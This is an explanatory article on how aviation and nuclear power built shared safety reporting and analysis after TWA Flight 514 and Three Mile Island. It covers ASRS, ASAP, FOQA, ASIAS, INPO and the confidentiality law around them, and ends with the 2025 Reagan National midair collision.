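# Noncompetitive safety information sharing in aviation and nuclear power, and whether it transfers to AI developers

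## How two industries came to treat safety as a shared matter

In noncompetitive safety information sharing, rival companies exchange what they learn about accidents, errors and equipment failures while still competing for customers. Two American industries have built lasting institutions for it. Airlines pool incident reports and flight data in a common programme and agree on fixes with aircraft makers and the federal government. The companies that run nuclear power plants pay for an institute that inspects their plants and passes lessons between them. Whether frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, could do the same depends a good deal on why the practice took hold in these industries.

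A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A precursor event is an earlier, milder event with the same causes as a later accident. The noncompetitive safety norm is the understanding among rival firms that they share safety lessons and do not use safety as a selling point against each other. Aviation and nuclear power each built much of their present system for sharing safety information after an accident with a precursor that was known inside one company but not beyond it.

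### TWA Flight 514

On December 1, 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 bound for Washington National Airport diverted to Dulles because high crosswinds had stopped landings at National. The plane hit the western slope of Mount Weather, Virginia, about 25 nautical miles short of Dulles, killing all 92 people aboard. The fullest account is the *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents.

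The aircraft was level at 7,000 feet and 44 miles out when a controller told the crew that they were "cleared" for the approach to runway 12. An approach is a published path to a runway, with a minimum altitude for each stretch. On this approach, the minimum was 3,400 feet until Round Hill, a point roughly 18 miles from the airport that arriving aircraft reached after crossing the mountain. Beyond Round Hill, it was 1,800 feet. The chart's overhead view showed the 3,400-foot minimum, but its side view began about six miles from the airport and showed only the 1,800-foot minimum. The captain announced 1,800 feet as the lowest altitude for the descent, and the first officer started down. On the way, the captain noticed the higher minimum, discussed it with his crew and decided that it did not apply to them. AOPA, an association of American pilots, points out that a standard descent path would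 have put the aircraft more than 8,000 feet above the ground at that distance.

The crew mistakenly descended because they believed that no controller would clear them for an approach until they were past all obstructions. Pilots had grown used to controllers steering them by radar and giving them altitudes. The controllers classed this flight as a "nonradar arrival", which left the crew responsible for avoiding the ground, but nobody told the crew this, and the controllers' handbook did not define the term. The NTSB named the decision to descend as the probable cause and attributed it to unclear procedures that pilots and controllers understood differently.

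About six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same mistake in the same place. They descended to 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, landed safely, and noticed the error only when they reviewed the chart afterwards. The NTSB did not name their airline, but *Boeing 727-231*, a later Federal Aviation Administration case study, identifies it as United. The crew reported the mistake through a programme United had started in January 1974, which let pilots report safety problems anonymously and promised not to punish them.

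United took the report seriously. A representative spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower and understood from them that controllers would issue this clearance at about 30 miles and watch the aircraft on radar if other duties allowed. United also showed the chart to several of its pilots, all of whom read it correctly. It concluded that it did not need to recommend anything to the FAA or change its own procedures. It did send its own crews a notice warning that the words "cleared for the approach" generally left them on their own, but TWA's crews never received the notice.

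Accounts differ on how much the FAA knew. CALLBACK's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), an article in NASA's monthly safety bulletin, says United notified the FAA. The FAA's case study describes the contact with the tower but then treats the agency as if no one had contacted it. Most likely, a local office heard about the event but the people who wrote national procedures did not. Even the local understanding did not last, since the controller cleared TWA 514 for its approach from 44 miles away.

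Several things kept the lesson where it was:

- Pilots had to report faults in navigation and ground equipment, but the FAA had no formal system through which they or controllers could report an unsafe procedure.
- Witnesses told the NTSB that people withheld such reports because they feared punishment.
- United had promised not to volunteer anything to outsiders that could identify a crew. This protected the source of the report, and it gave the airline a reason for caution about what it passed on.
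- Airlines had no accepted way to alert one another.

Commercial rivalry is missing from this list. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that United kept quiet to gain an advantage over TWA.

United's silence does not fully explain the accident. The US Air Force and TWA, the airline that later lost the aircraft, had already told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach", and the NTSB listed the agency's failure to act as a contributing factor. United could have added a specific case, with the runway, the chart and the altitude. The FAA judges that wider distribution of this information might have prevented the accident. Another crew's experience supports that judgment, because it shows that pilots who knew about the ambiguity could resolve it by asking the controller. About half an hour before the crash, that crew received a similar clearance, asked for the minimum altitude,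 accepted radar guidance and landed without trouble.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

The nuclear case involves a pressurized water reactor, in which pumps push water through the hot core at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. The water then transfers its heat in steam generators, which are kept filled by a separate water supply called feedwater. A tank called the pressurizer holds the pressure steady, and a relief valve on it opens when the pressure gets too high. Operators at the time judged how much water the whole system held by the water level in the pressurizer.

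On September 24, 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a feedwater valve. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Precursor Description and Data*, which gives the date as October 7, one steam generator then lost its water, so less heat left the reactor and the pressure rose. The relief valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. An operator shut the reactor down by hand, but water kept escaping through the valve, and within six minutes the pressure was low enough for the remaining water to boil.

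Steam forming elsewhere in the system then pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the main water level indicator read full while the reactor was losing water. Misled by this reading, the operators cut back high pressure injection, the emergency pumps that force cooling water into the reactor. About 25 minutes into the event, an operator realised that the relief valve was open and closed a second valve behind it, which ended the leak.

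Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactors at both Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, and some of its engineers saw that the trouble went beyond a faulty valve. Joseph Kelly discussed the Davis-Besse event with a colleague, Bert Dunn, and on November 1, 1977 wrote a memo titled "Customer Guidance on High Pressure Injection Operation", according to the hearing index of the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into Three Mile Island. The index also lists a reply to Kelly from J. F. Walters, two memos from Dunn to Jim Taylor, and another to B. A. Karrasch. The engineers were sending these memos to each other, although the warning was meant for customers.

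The lesson from a similar event at the Davis-Besse plant had not reached the control room at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania by March 28, 1979. That day, as at Davis-Besse, feedwater stopped, the relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose and the operators cut back the emergency water. They did not find the open valve in time, and part of the core melted. Mike Derivan, who had been shift supervisor at Davis-Besse, writes in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the two events started almost identically. According to Walker's *Three Mile Island* (2004), a history sponsored by the NRC, the plant did not release enough radiation to seriously threaten its neighbours' health. It was still the worst accident in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

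The obstacles resembled those in aviation. Different utilities ran the two plants, and the industry had no network for sharing operating experience between them. The manufacturer had a link to both, but it kept its memos inside the company. The regulator, the NRC, did not fill the gap. *Three Mile Island*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that the NRC had known of many of the deficiencies behind the accident for some time but had not considered most of them important.

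It is harder to say whether the memos would have saved the plant. In July 1979 the NRC's staff were asked, on the basis of two newspaper articles, whether the company's internal analyses might have prevented the accident or made it much less serious if plants had received them in time. The NRC's *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* restates that question. An analysis centre that the utilities set up after the accident provides some support for the idea. It counted roughly two dozen contributing factors and found that a small change in almost any one of them would have avoided the damage. A clear instruction to leave the emergency pumps running could plausibly have been such a change. But this finding came from the industry itself, and it implies that many other changes could also have saved the plant.

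### What the norm covers

The practical case for pooling safety reports is that a single firm seldom has enough events to tell a slip from a pattern. A precursor event is only a near miss at the time, and a company sees many of those. At United, one crew misread a chart that several other pilots read correctly, which looks like one crew's slip. Two or three such reports from different airlines would have looked like a flaw in the procedure.

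Firms that follow the norm share what they learn about safety and do not tell customers that a rival is dangerous. They remain free to compete on nearly everything else. Airlines compete on fares, routes and schedules, and aircraft makers compete on products. Reactor builders have competed just as hard. Walker describes how General Electric offered in 1963 to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed $66 million, expecting to lose money. Westinghouse responded with similar offers, and together the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The norm allows such price wars. It also allows a firm to spend more on safety than its rivals do, as long as it shares what it learns.

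### Regulators, investigators and sharing bodies

Readers new to the field often run together three jobs that the United States gives to different organisations.

Regulators write and enforce rules, the FAA for aviation and the NRC for reactors. After TWA 514, the FAA required airlines to install a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to terrain, and changed its procedures so that controllers would state altitude limits. No voluntary body can impose equipment on a whole fleet. But because a regulator can punish people who admit mistakes, they have reason not to confide in it. The FAA also ran air traffic control, so a pilot who complained about a confusing clearance was complaining to the agency that had issued it.

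An accident investigator explains accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The NTSB sent the FAA 14 recommendations after TWA 514 and, because it was independent, could say openly that the FAA had been unresponsive to pilots' concerns. It also revealed the United event, but only after 92 people had died. Nuclear power had no permanent investigator of this kind, so the president had to appoint a commission after Three Mile Island.

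An industry sharing body works on events that have not yet caused a death. Two organisations do this in aviation. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools airlines' reports and flight data, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings government and industry together to agree on fixes. The nuclear counterpart is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* makes the case for INPO. The commissioners wanted a strict regulator, but they argued that compliance with government rules does not guarantee safety, and that the industry "must also set and police its own standards of excellence". They asked for independent evaluations of plants, systematic review of operating experience at every plant, and an international network to get the findings quickly to whoever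 needed them. Such a network could have brought the Davis-Besse warning to Three Mile Island. The commissioners suggested that the "recently created" INPO, or a similar organization, might take on this role.

The utilities had begun to organize before the commission reported. In *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a talk given just as the report came out, John Selby, head of the Michigan utility Consumers Power, described how eight senior utility executives formed an oversight committee in April 1979. A related industry committee then proposed the institute. Selby expected membership to be voluntary, with nuclear insurance available only to members. He also held that the utilities' own efforts mattered more to real safety than regulation did, a view that suited a utility chairman. The commission wanted both regulation and effort from the utilities.

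An early plan, the *Discussion Paper on the Establishment of an Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, proposed a staff of 200, running costs of about $11 million a year and a board that the member utilities would elect from their own ranks. Some of its advisers came from outside the industry, including Jerome Lederer, a former director of safety at NASA who had also led the Flight Safety Foundation. The nuclear industry therefore had some aviation experience to draw on when it designed its institute.

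In aviation, safety information sharing began with the government. In 1975 the FAA agreed to pay for a confidential reporting scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and asked NASA to run it because NASA was neutral. ASRS began receiving reports in 1976. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) and the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing program (ASIAS) came later.

| Body | Job | Who stands behind it | Who takes part |
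|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Aviation regulator; also runs air traffic control | Federal government | Airlines, manufacturers and pilots, under legal obligation |
| NTSB | Accident investigator | Federal government | No members |
| ASRS (1976) | Confidential reporting | FAA pays, NASA runs it | Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers, voluntarily |
| ASIAS | Pooling of reports and flight data | Government and industry jointly | Airlines that contribute data |
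| CAST | Agreement on fixes | Government and industry jointly | Government agencies and aviation companies |
| NRC (1975) | Nuclear regulator | Federal government | Plant operators, under legal obligation |
| INPO (1979) | Plant inspection and sharing of lessons | Nuclear operators | The operators themselves |

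## How people and firms are protected when they report

A pilot who reports a mistake gives other people evidence against him. The FAA can fine him or suspend the certificate he needs to fly, and his airline can discipline him. A written report also creates risks for the airline that holds it, because lawyers for injured passengers can demand it, a journalist can publish it, and a rival can use it to win customers. United's 1974 promise to its crews covered only discipline by United, since an airline cannot make promises on behalf of the FAA or a court.

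*The Close Calls We Don't Talk About* (Ryan, 2026) describes a Senate hearing that raised concerns that open-records laws, which let the public request government files, may be limiting the safety data airports can gather. Aviation and nuclear power have built up their protections piecemeal, and each one addresses only some of the risks of reporting.

### Reports to NASA

The FAA pays for ASRS but does not normally learn who files the reports. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA's explanation that it knew its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the scheme.

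The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) invites pilots, controllers, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers "or any other person" to report safety problems to NASA. These can include a near collision, a confusing procedure, a maintenance fault or a problem with a drone.

NASA's staff first check each report for crimes and accidents. They leave the names in these reports and send those about crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and those about accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. From every other report they delete whatever could identify the reporter or anyone else involved. If the hazard is urgent, they promptly pass on the de-identified information. According to NASA, the staff who do this are active and retired pilots, retired controllers and retired mechanics.

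The reporter's name is on a detachable strip, which a NASA analyst can use to contact the reporter with questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. In 2021 the FAA stated that nobody had breached the scheme's confidentiality under NASA's management. The FAA sponsors the scheme, but its claim is believable because NASA returns the strips and so holds very few names that it could leak.

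Two legal protections go with the report. FAA regulations bar the agency from using an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action, except where it concerns a crime or an accident. This does little for a pilot whose mistake also showed up on a controller's radar, since the FAA remains free to act on evidence from elsewhere. For that situation the FAA offers a limited waiver of penalties. It may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine him or suspend his certificate if he meets these conditions:

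- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found him in violation in an enforcement action during the previous five years.
- He can prove that he sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is the pilot's proof that he filed a report. Because the FAA may still record the violation, a pilot can in practice rely on the waiver only about once every five years. The waiver also has a weaker legal footing than the ban on using reports, because the ban is a regulation and the waiver is a policy in a circular that the FAA says lacks the force of law.

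ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since it began, according to NASA's *CALLBACK*. These counts are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, because people choose what to report and the waiver gives pilots good reason to file even when they are not sure they broke a rule.

### One pilot's report to an airline

ASRS protects people by keeping their names from the FAA. In the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), an FAA representative helps review the report, and the reporter relies on a promise instead. The airline, its union and the FAA set the terms of that promise in a written agreement.

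Suppose a first officer descends below the altitude a controller assigned, notices, and climbs back. She files a report with her airline's ASAP manager, who forwards it to an event review committee. The committee has one representative each from the airline, the union and the FAA.

The committee starts from a presumption in her favour, which Congress created in 2018 in a provision that the FAA reprints as *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*. The airline can circulate her report internally before the committee reviews it if it attaches a disclaimer.

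The members then consider whether anything disqualifies the report. The FAA's *Lessons Learned Best Practices* lists several grounds, including late filing, repeated violations and not having been an employee when the event happened. A late report may still be accepted, because the FAA's current guidance, *AC 120-66C* (2020), gives committees discretion over lateness. They have far less discretion over what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification.

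Consensus requires more than a majority vote. The FAA's *AC 120-66B* (2002), an earlier version of the guidance, defined it as the voluntary agreement of every representative. Here the members would probably accept the report and might ask the first officer to take extra training. If she failed to complete it, she could lose her place in the programme.

The FAA takes no enforcement action over an apparent violation if the committee accepts the report and does not later exclude it. If the committee excludes the report, the FAA may investigate. The *ASAP Client Guide* (2026), which the aviation safety company WYVERN wrote for its customers, also distinguishes "sole-source" reports, where all the evidence for the event comes from the report itself. These reports are the best argument for the programme, since without them the FAA would have had no case to pursue and the airline would have had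 nothing to learn from.

Giving up anonymity lets the committee question the first officer, retrain her and check that she has finished the training. NASA can do none of this once it has returned the strip. She can also report to both schemes. If the committee rejects her report, the ASRS waiver might still spare her a penalty, provided she wrote to NASA within the 10 days.

An operator cannot easily tell from the number of reports whether its programme is working. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs a shared ASAP for smaller operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) counted 1,072 reports from 292 members in the first half of 2025, an average of fewer than four each. Monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggested seasonal effects, better compliance and training as possible explanations, but said people might also be reporting less.

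### Flight data

Unlike ASRS and ASAP, Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA) does not depend on someone deciding to report a problem. Equipment on ordinary flights records speed, altitude, engine settings and much else, and analysts search the recordings for events the crew may not have noticed, such as an approach flown too fast.

Pilots cannot withhold the data recorded on their flights, so protecting them depends on limiting who can link a flight to its crew. Airlines usually give that power to a "gatekeeper", often a pilot from the union. Analysts see the event but not the crew's names. If they need to know why it happened, the gatekeeper can contact the crew and relay their explanation.

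Airlines remove identities from their data and combine it before the FAA receives it. Under its FOQA rule, the FAA may not use data from an approved programme in an enforcement action against the airline or its employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The rule restrains only the FAA, so whether an airline may discipline a pilot over a recording depends on its agreement with its crews.

### Keeping reports out of the public record

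Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may request a federal agency's records, and the agency must release them unless an exemption applies. A newspaper or competitor could therefore obtain a candid report that an airline gave the FAA.

Congress allowed the FAA to withhold safety information that people provide voluntarily, and the agency's rules for doing so are in 14 CFR Part 193. Before it can withhold a type of information, the FAA must issue an order finding that people provide it voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, that disclosure would discourage people from providing it, and that withholding it is consistent with the agency's duties. One order covers ASAP, and the FAA has proposed amending it to apply to any air carrier, repair station or other organisation with an accepted programme.

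The newest order protects the US Aviation Safety Team (USAST), a group of government and industry representatives that looks for hazards affecting more than one company. It grew out of the board that ran ASIAS, the airlines' data-pooling programme. The FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) explains the agency's reasons. Companies submit possible hazards to a central registry before anyone has confirmed them, so early publication could spread false claims. The FAA also expects companies to withhold information if the public might see it. It bases this expectation on companies' incentives and does not cite any company that has withheld information.

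The FAA finalised the order on October 28, 2026. According to *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026), the order protects safety reports, risk assessments, meeting records and information about whether companies have carried out recommended improvements. The protection can last indefinitely. It does not cover possible crimes, falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse, and the FAA may still publish de-identified or combined information to explain a rule change.

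### Reports in lawsuits

Part 193 controls what the FAA releases, but it does not stop a passenger's lawyer from asking the airline for its own copy of the information. Federal courts have disagreed about whether the airline must hand it over.

After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida gave the airline's ASAP material a qualified privilege, which the victims' lawyers could overcome only by showing a sufficient need for the material. In 2006 a Comair plane tried to take off from the wrong runway at Lexington and crashed, killing 49 people. In that case, however, a federal court in Kentucky refused in 2008 to recognise a privilege for the airline's ASAP reports.

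An airline therefore cannot promise its pilots that their reports will never appear in a lawsuit. NASA's ASRS gives reporters more protection, because a lawyer who obtained one of its files would usually find no name in it.

### Nuclear reports and the public

INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, is a private organisation, so FOIA applies to its reports only when copies are in the NRC's files. The two bodies addressed this in a 1988 agreement. INPO expected its members to let the NRC read their evaluation reports, and NRC managers could also read the final versions at INPO's offices in Atlanta. The NRC agreed to use its best efforts to prevent unauthorised disclosure of any confidential INPO documents it received.

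People who lived near the plants objected to keeping INPO's reports private. In April 1990 Retire Nine Mile One, a citizens' coalition concerned about a reactor in New York State, wrote to Senator Alfonse D'Amato that the reports should be published as the NRC's own would be. The coalition accepted that organisations may evaluate themselves in private, but argued that INPO was in effect standing in for a public agency, because the NRC had handed over some of its monitoring to INPO to avoid duplicating the work. D'Amato (1990) forwarded the letter to the NRC and asked for its views.

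The coalition offered the Seabrook nuclear plant as evidence. Citizens' groups had obtained INPO's reports on Seabrook and, according to the coalition, found problems that the NRC had never addressed when licensing the plant. Some affected crucial safety systems, and the company admitted that it would not deal with them until the plant was running at full power. The coalition also cited an INPO memorandum that argued for keeping the reports secret because the public or politicians might otherwise press the NRC to take regulatory action over INPO's findings. The coalition wanted the reports published in order to create that pressure.

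The letter understated how much the NRC knew. The coalition was right that INPO did not have to share its findings, but the 1988 agreement let NRC staff read them. However, the same agreement supports the rest of the complaint. The NRC said it intended to minimise its own evaluations where they would duplicate INPO's. It would pursue INPO's findings mainly when they involved potentially significant safety problems and the NRC had no other reasonable way to do its job. Each time the NRC relied on INPO in this way, a report the public could not read replaced one it might have read.

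A lawsuit over the same question was already under way. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, had asked the NRC for INPO safety reports that the agency held, and the NRC had refused. The dispute was over whether a FOIA exemption for confidential commercial information covered the reports. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., sided with the NRC, holding that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. INPO did not customarily release its reports, so the NRC could withhold them.

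The court kept an older and stricter test for information that the government compels a company to provide. To withhold such information, someone usually had to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get similar information in future. The Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Commercial information now counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. INPO's reports fit this description well, given what the NRC agreed to in 1988. The change matters more for reports that companies must file, which are now harder for the public to obtain.

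### Does candour depend on secrecy?

Defenders of confidentiality reply that the public would gain little from a right to see these reports, because people would stop writing them honestly. This is plausible for people reporting their own mistakes, given what witnesses told the NTSB after TWA 514.

The evidence is thinner for companies. The Kentucky ruling offers a rough test, because it showed every airline that a court might order it to hand over its ASAP reports. The NBAA's *Sharing Aviation Safety Data Is a Good Thing* (2017), an article from a business aviation association, reported that the airlines taking part in ASIAS accounted for more than 99 percent of US air carrier operations and that no airline had ever left over security or privacy concerns. This is weak evidence, because the association was recruiting members for the programme and one district court's ruling does not bind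 the others. Still, airlines evidently did not need complete protection to take part.

NASA hides the names of people who report hazards but publishes findings from their reports, so the public learns about the hazards. This works because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. There are far fewer nuclear plants, and a detailed account of an event would often identify the plant. INPO has kept much more to itself. In *Nuclear (Information) Power*, written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2016) praised the industry for sharing its experience but wrote that it guarded INPO's reports very closely. He could not cite any of them, but he did cite a national laboratory's study of emergency generators, which used a decade of INPO's data on component failures. Combined data like this can be shared with outsiders without revealing which plant it came from.

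The new USAST order protects information about whether a company has carried out a recommended improvement. This protection is the hardest to justify, because the information records what the company did about a known hazard, and nobody has to admit a mistake to provide it. The FAA replies that the improvements are voluntary and that it needs the information to judge whether they work. A company that feared bad publicity could stop reporting its progress or decline the improvement. That may be right, but the protection means passengers can't use these records to find out which airlines have made the fixes.

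## How airlines pool their data in ASIAS

Even if its pilots report freely, an airline has data only on its own flights, which are often too few to show whether an error is isolated or part of a pattern. In October 2007 the FAA and the airlines launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to look for patterns across the industry.

Member airlines send their ASAP reports and FOQA recordings to the MITRE Corporation, not to the FAA or to each other. MITRE is a not-for-profit company that runs a research centre for the FAA. It acts as the trusted third party, a body that holds rivals' data and is neither their competitor nor their regulator. Because MITRE works for the FAA, its separation from the agency depends on written agreements and on its record of keeping them.

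### From the aircraft to a shared finding

Suppose a jet descending towards a hilly airport gets a warning that it is about to hit the ground, but the crew can see that it isn't. The aircraft's recorder stores the flight path, and the airline's mechanics later download it. The first officer may also file an ASAP report. Before either record leaves the airline, staff remove anything that identifies the crew or the company, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (2013), an audit by the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department.

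Some recordings never reach ASIAS. One airline told the auditors that it captured only about 60 to 75 percent of its flight data each month because it had too few maintenance workers to download it. Failed sensors also leave gaps in the data. MITRE can spot these gaps but can only ask the airline to fix them.

Airlines label the same kind of event differently, so MITRE then uses software to sort their reports into common categories and extract locations from crews' accounts. McCollum explains in *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety*, an article for MITRE, that its analysts merge the airlines' data with radar tracks, weather and air traffic procedures. For the jet in the example, the recording would show what the aircraft did, the report would show how the crew interpreted the warning, and the procedures would show where the aircraft should have been.

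Members agreed in 2015 to let MITRE merge their data flight by flight. The history in ASIAS's *About* mentions a 2021 study of abnormal landing-guidance signals that would have been impossible without merged data. But merging weakens de-identification. The combination of a flight's time and path is nearly unique, and anyone can buy aircraft position data, so a person with access to a merged record could probably work out which airline it came from. Members therefore depend on MITRE to control who sees the records, not just on the removal of names.

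When analysts finish a study, members can read the results on a password-protected portal. More than 500 airline safety professionals also discuss safety problems, including ASIAS findings, at InfoShare, a closed meeting held twice a year. Findings that need an industry-wide fix go to a safety team such as CAST. The FAA has turned other findings into alerts to operators, beginning in 2014 with one about takeoffs with the wing flaps retracted.

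### Who approves a study and who sees the data

Each airline signs a memorandum with MITRE that covers how MITRE collects, stores, uses and shares the airline's data. The airline still owns the data, and no other member can view it directly. The principles on ASIAS's *About* page limit the data's use to finding, monitoring and reducing safety problems that affect the whole system, and they prohibit using it to punish anyone.

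The auditors reported in 2013 that an executive board approved every ASIAS analysis. The FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and labour organisations all had seats on the board, so the FAA alone could not order a study of an airline it suspected. In 2024 ASIAS became part of USAST, the government and industry team now responsible for protecting members' trust.

The FAA helped found ASIAS, but few FAA staff could see the confidential data. In 2013 the agency had about 70 accounts for that data, mainly for people working on CAST or on ASIAS itself. Most inspectors who oversee airlines had no access. An inspector might see an airline's voluntary reports if the airline chose to show them, or might join an approved study under strict nondisclosure rules.

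This restriction keeps potentially useful information from FAA inspectors. Of 292 FAA inspectors and analysts who knew something about ASIAS, 216 told the auditors that national trends from voluntary data would improve their oversight. If other airlines were having trouble with a type of aircraft, inspectors could check for the same trouble at the airlines they oversee. The FAA had promised a way to pass on such trends by December 2010, then postponed it to December 2015. A follow-up audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2021) found that inspectors still could not see them. Confidentiality does not fully explain the delay, because the auditors had asked only for combined trends with the identities removed.

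Accident investigators also have limited access to ASIAS. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB may request information only in connection with specific US airline accidents, so it cannot search the data for risks that have not yet caused one. The executive board must approve each request and anything the NTSB wants to publish from what it receives.

### Comparing an airline with the total

Since 2010 ASIAS has published benchmarks that let an airline compare its record with a combined figure for the industry. Suppose an airline finds that 12 in every 1,000 of its approaches to a certain airport are too fast, while the combined rate is 7. It has a reason to examine its training or procedures there, but it can't tell which rivals do better and has no result it could advertise.

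The method needs enough contributors to work. If only two airlines flew to that airport, either could subtract its own flights from the total to find the other's.

Gaps in the data also limit the benchmarks. Member airlines flew 95 percent of US airline operations in 2013, but ASIAS held flight recordings for only about 41 percent. Some airlines had no FOQA programme, and some older aircraft lacked the equipment. ASIAS had no recordings for some aircraft types that made between 100,000 and 360,000 flights a year.

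Coverage has grown since then. ASIAS began with seven airlines by its own count, four according to McCollum, and 11 according to the 2013 audit. The audit found 44 members by January 2013, with recordings from over 9 million flights. By September 2020 there were 41 airlines, accounting for 99 percent of US air carrier operations by the FAA's estimate. More than 220 operators have now signed up, but that figure also includes private and business aviation and helicopters.

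### The terrain warning study

The false warning example comes from the first study ASIAS completed. After TWA 514, the FAA required airlines to install ground proximity warning systems, and later aircraft carry a more advanced version called a terrain awareness warning system. Pilots flying in Northern California were reporting more warnings that seemed wrong or too cautious. Crews who hear many false warnings may react more slowly to a real one.

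MITRE's analysts merged several kinds of data and identified the conditions that set off warnings when an aircraft was in no danger. The findings helped them find other places across the country where crews often got such warnings. A single airline would have struggled to find those places because it would have needed data from areas where it seldom flew.

ASIAS finished the study in 2008, and in 2009 CAST adopted its first fixes based on ASIAS data. The analysis eventually led to three fixes. According to McCollum, responses to ASIAS studies have included new airspace procedures, redesigned cockpit equipment and extra crew training.

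Studies like this were at first a small part of the industry's work. According to the 2013 audit, only five of the 76 fixes that CAST had identified since 2007 came from confidential ASIAS data. The FAA wanted ASIAS to predict risks before an incident revealed them, and it planned to add the capabilities this required through 2018. At the time of the 2021 audit, it did not expect to have them fully in place until 2025.

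### The collision near Reagan National

On January 29, 2025, a PSA Airlines regional jet approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The helicopter was on a published route that ran close to one runway's approach path. Its crew was supposed to stay below 200 feet, but the aircraft collided at 278 feet, according to the public radio station KBIA (2025).

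Six weeks later the NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that data from before the accident had shown the danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024 there were 944,179 commercial operations at the airport and 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters. In 85 of these events the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically.

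The larger number works out to 390 encounters a month, which matches the rate that *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) gives for aircraft within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Many of these encounters may have been routine, because controllers near the airport often relied on pilots to see and avoid each other. Price, who led the NTSB's safety data group, also reports about 66 encounters a month within 1,000 feet and about six within 500. There was no standard definition of a close encounter, and the first estimates from ASIAS conflicted with later ones.

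The NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes who held each kind of data. Much of that data concerns a cockpit system that first warns pilots about nearby traffic and then, if the danger grows, tells them to climb or descend.

| Data | What it contained for the Reagan National area | Who mainly held it |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' ASAP reports | 85 close calls between airplanes and helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
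| Controllers' mandatory reports | 90 such close calls, March 2013 to March 2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
| Airlines' flight recordings | 5,328 traffic warnings and 78 climb-or-descend commands caused by helicopters, 2021 to 2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| ARIA, an FAA system that ranks encounters by risk | About 390 encounters a month within one nautical mile and 400 feet | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
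| PDARS, an FAA system that reconstructs flight paths | About 66 encounters a month within 1,000 feet | FAA air traffic staff |
| Reports to NASA (ASRS) | 33 close calls, 1988 to 2024 | The public |
| Army near-miss reports | None | The Army |

Some of these records closely resembled the accident. In over half of the cases in the airlines' recordings, the helicopter may have been above its altitude limit, and two-thirds of the cases happened at night. In April 2024 an airline pilot told NASA about passing roughly 300 feet above a helicopter that controllers had not mentioned. The pilot suggested better separation between landing aircraft and helicopters flying along the river.

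### Why nobody acted

ASIAS had access to ARIA's data and could have used it to study the airspace around Reagan National. It had done similar work before. It began a study of midair collision risk in 2008, and in 2022 its analysis helped an FAA and industry team redesign an approach to one of two parallel runways at Denver. But nobody routinely added up the encounters near Reagan National. ARIA scored each encounter separately and sent the riskiest to reviewers, which made it hard to notice thousands of less risky encounters in the same place.

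The usual comparison with other airports would have been reassuring about Reagan National. From February 2020 to February 2025, cockpit systems near the airport issued commands to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7. The airport ranked 114th of 257. That rate covered conflicts with every kind of aircraft, so it could look normal while one helicopter route was dangerous. It is also a weak guide to risk close to a runway, because the systems suppress these commands at low altitude.

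Voluntary reports had a similar problem. Pilots filed 16,116 ASAP reports related to the airport during the period of the 85 close calls with helicopters, or about 190 reports for each close call. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chair, told CBS News that people may have come to see the encounters as normal and therefore as "noise in the data".

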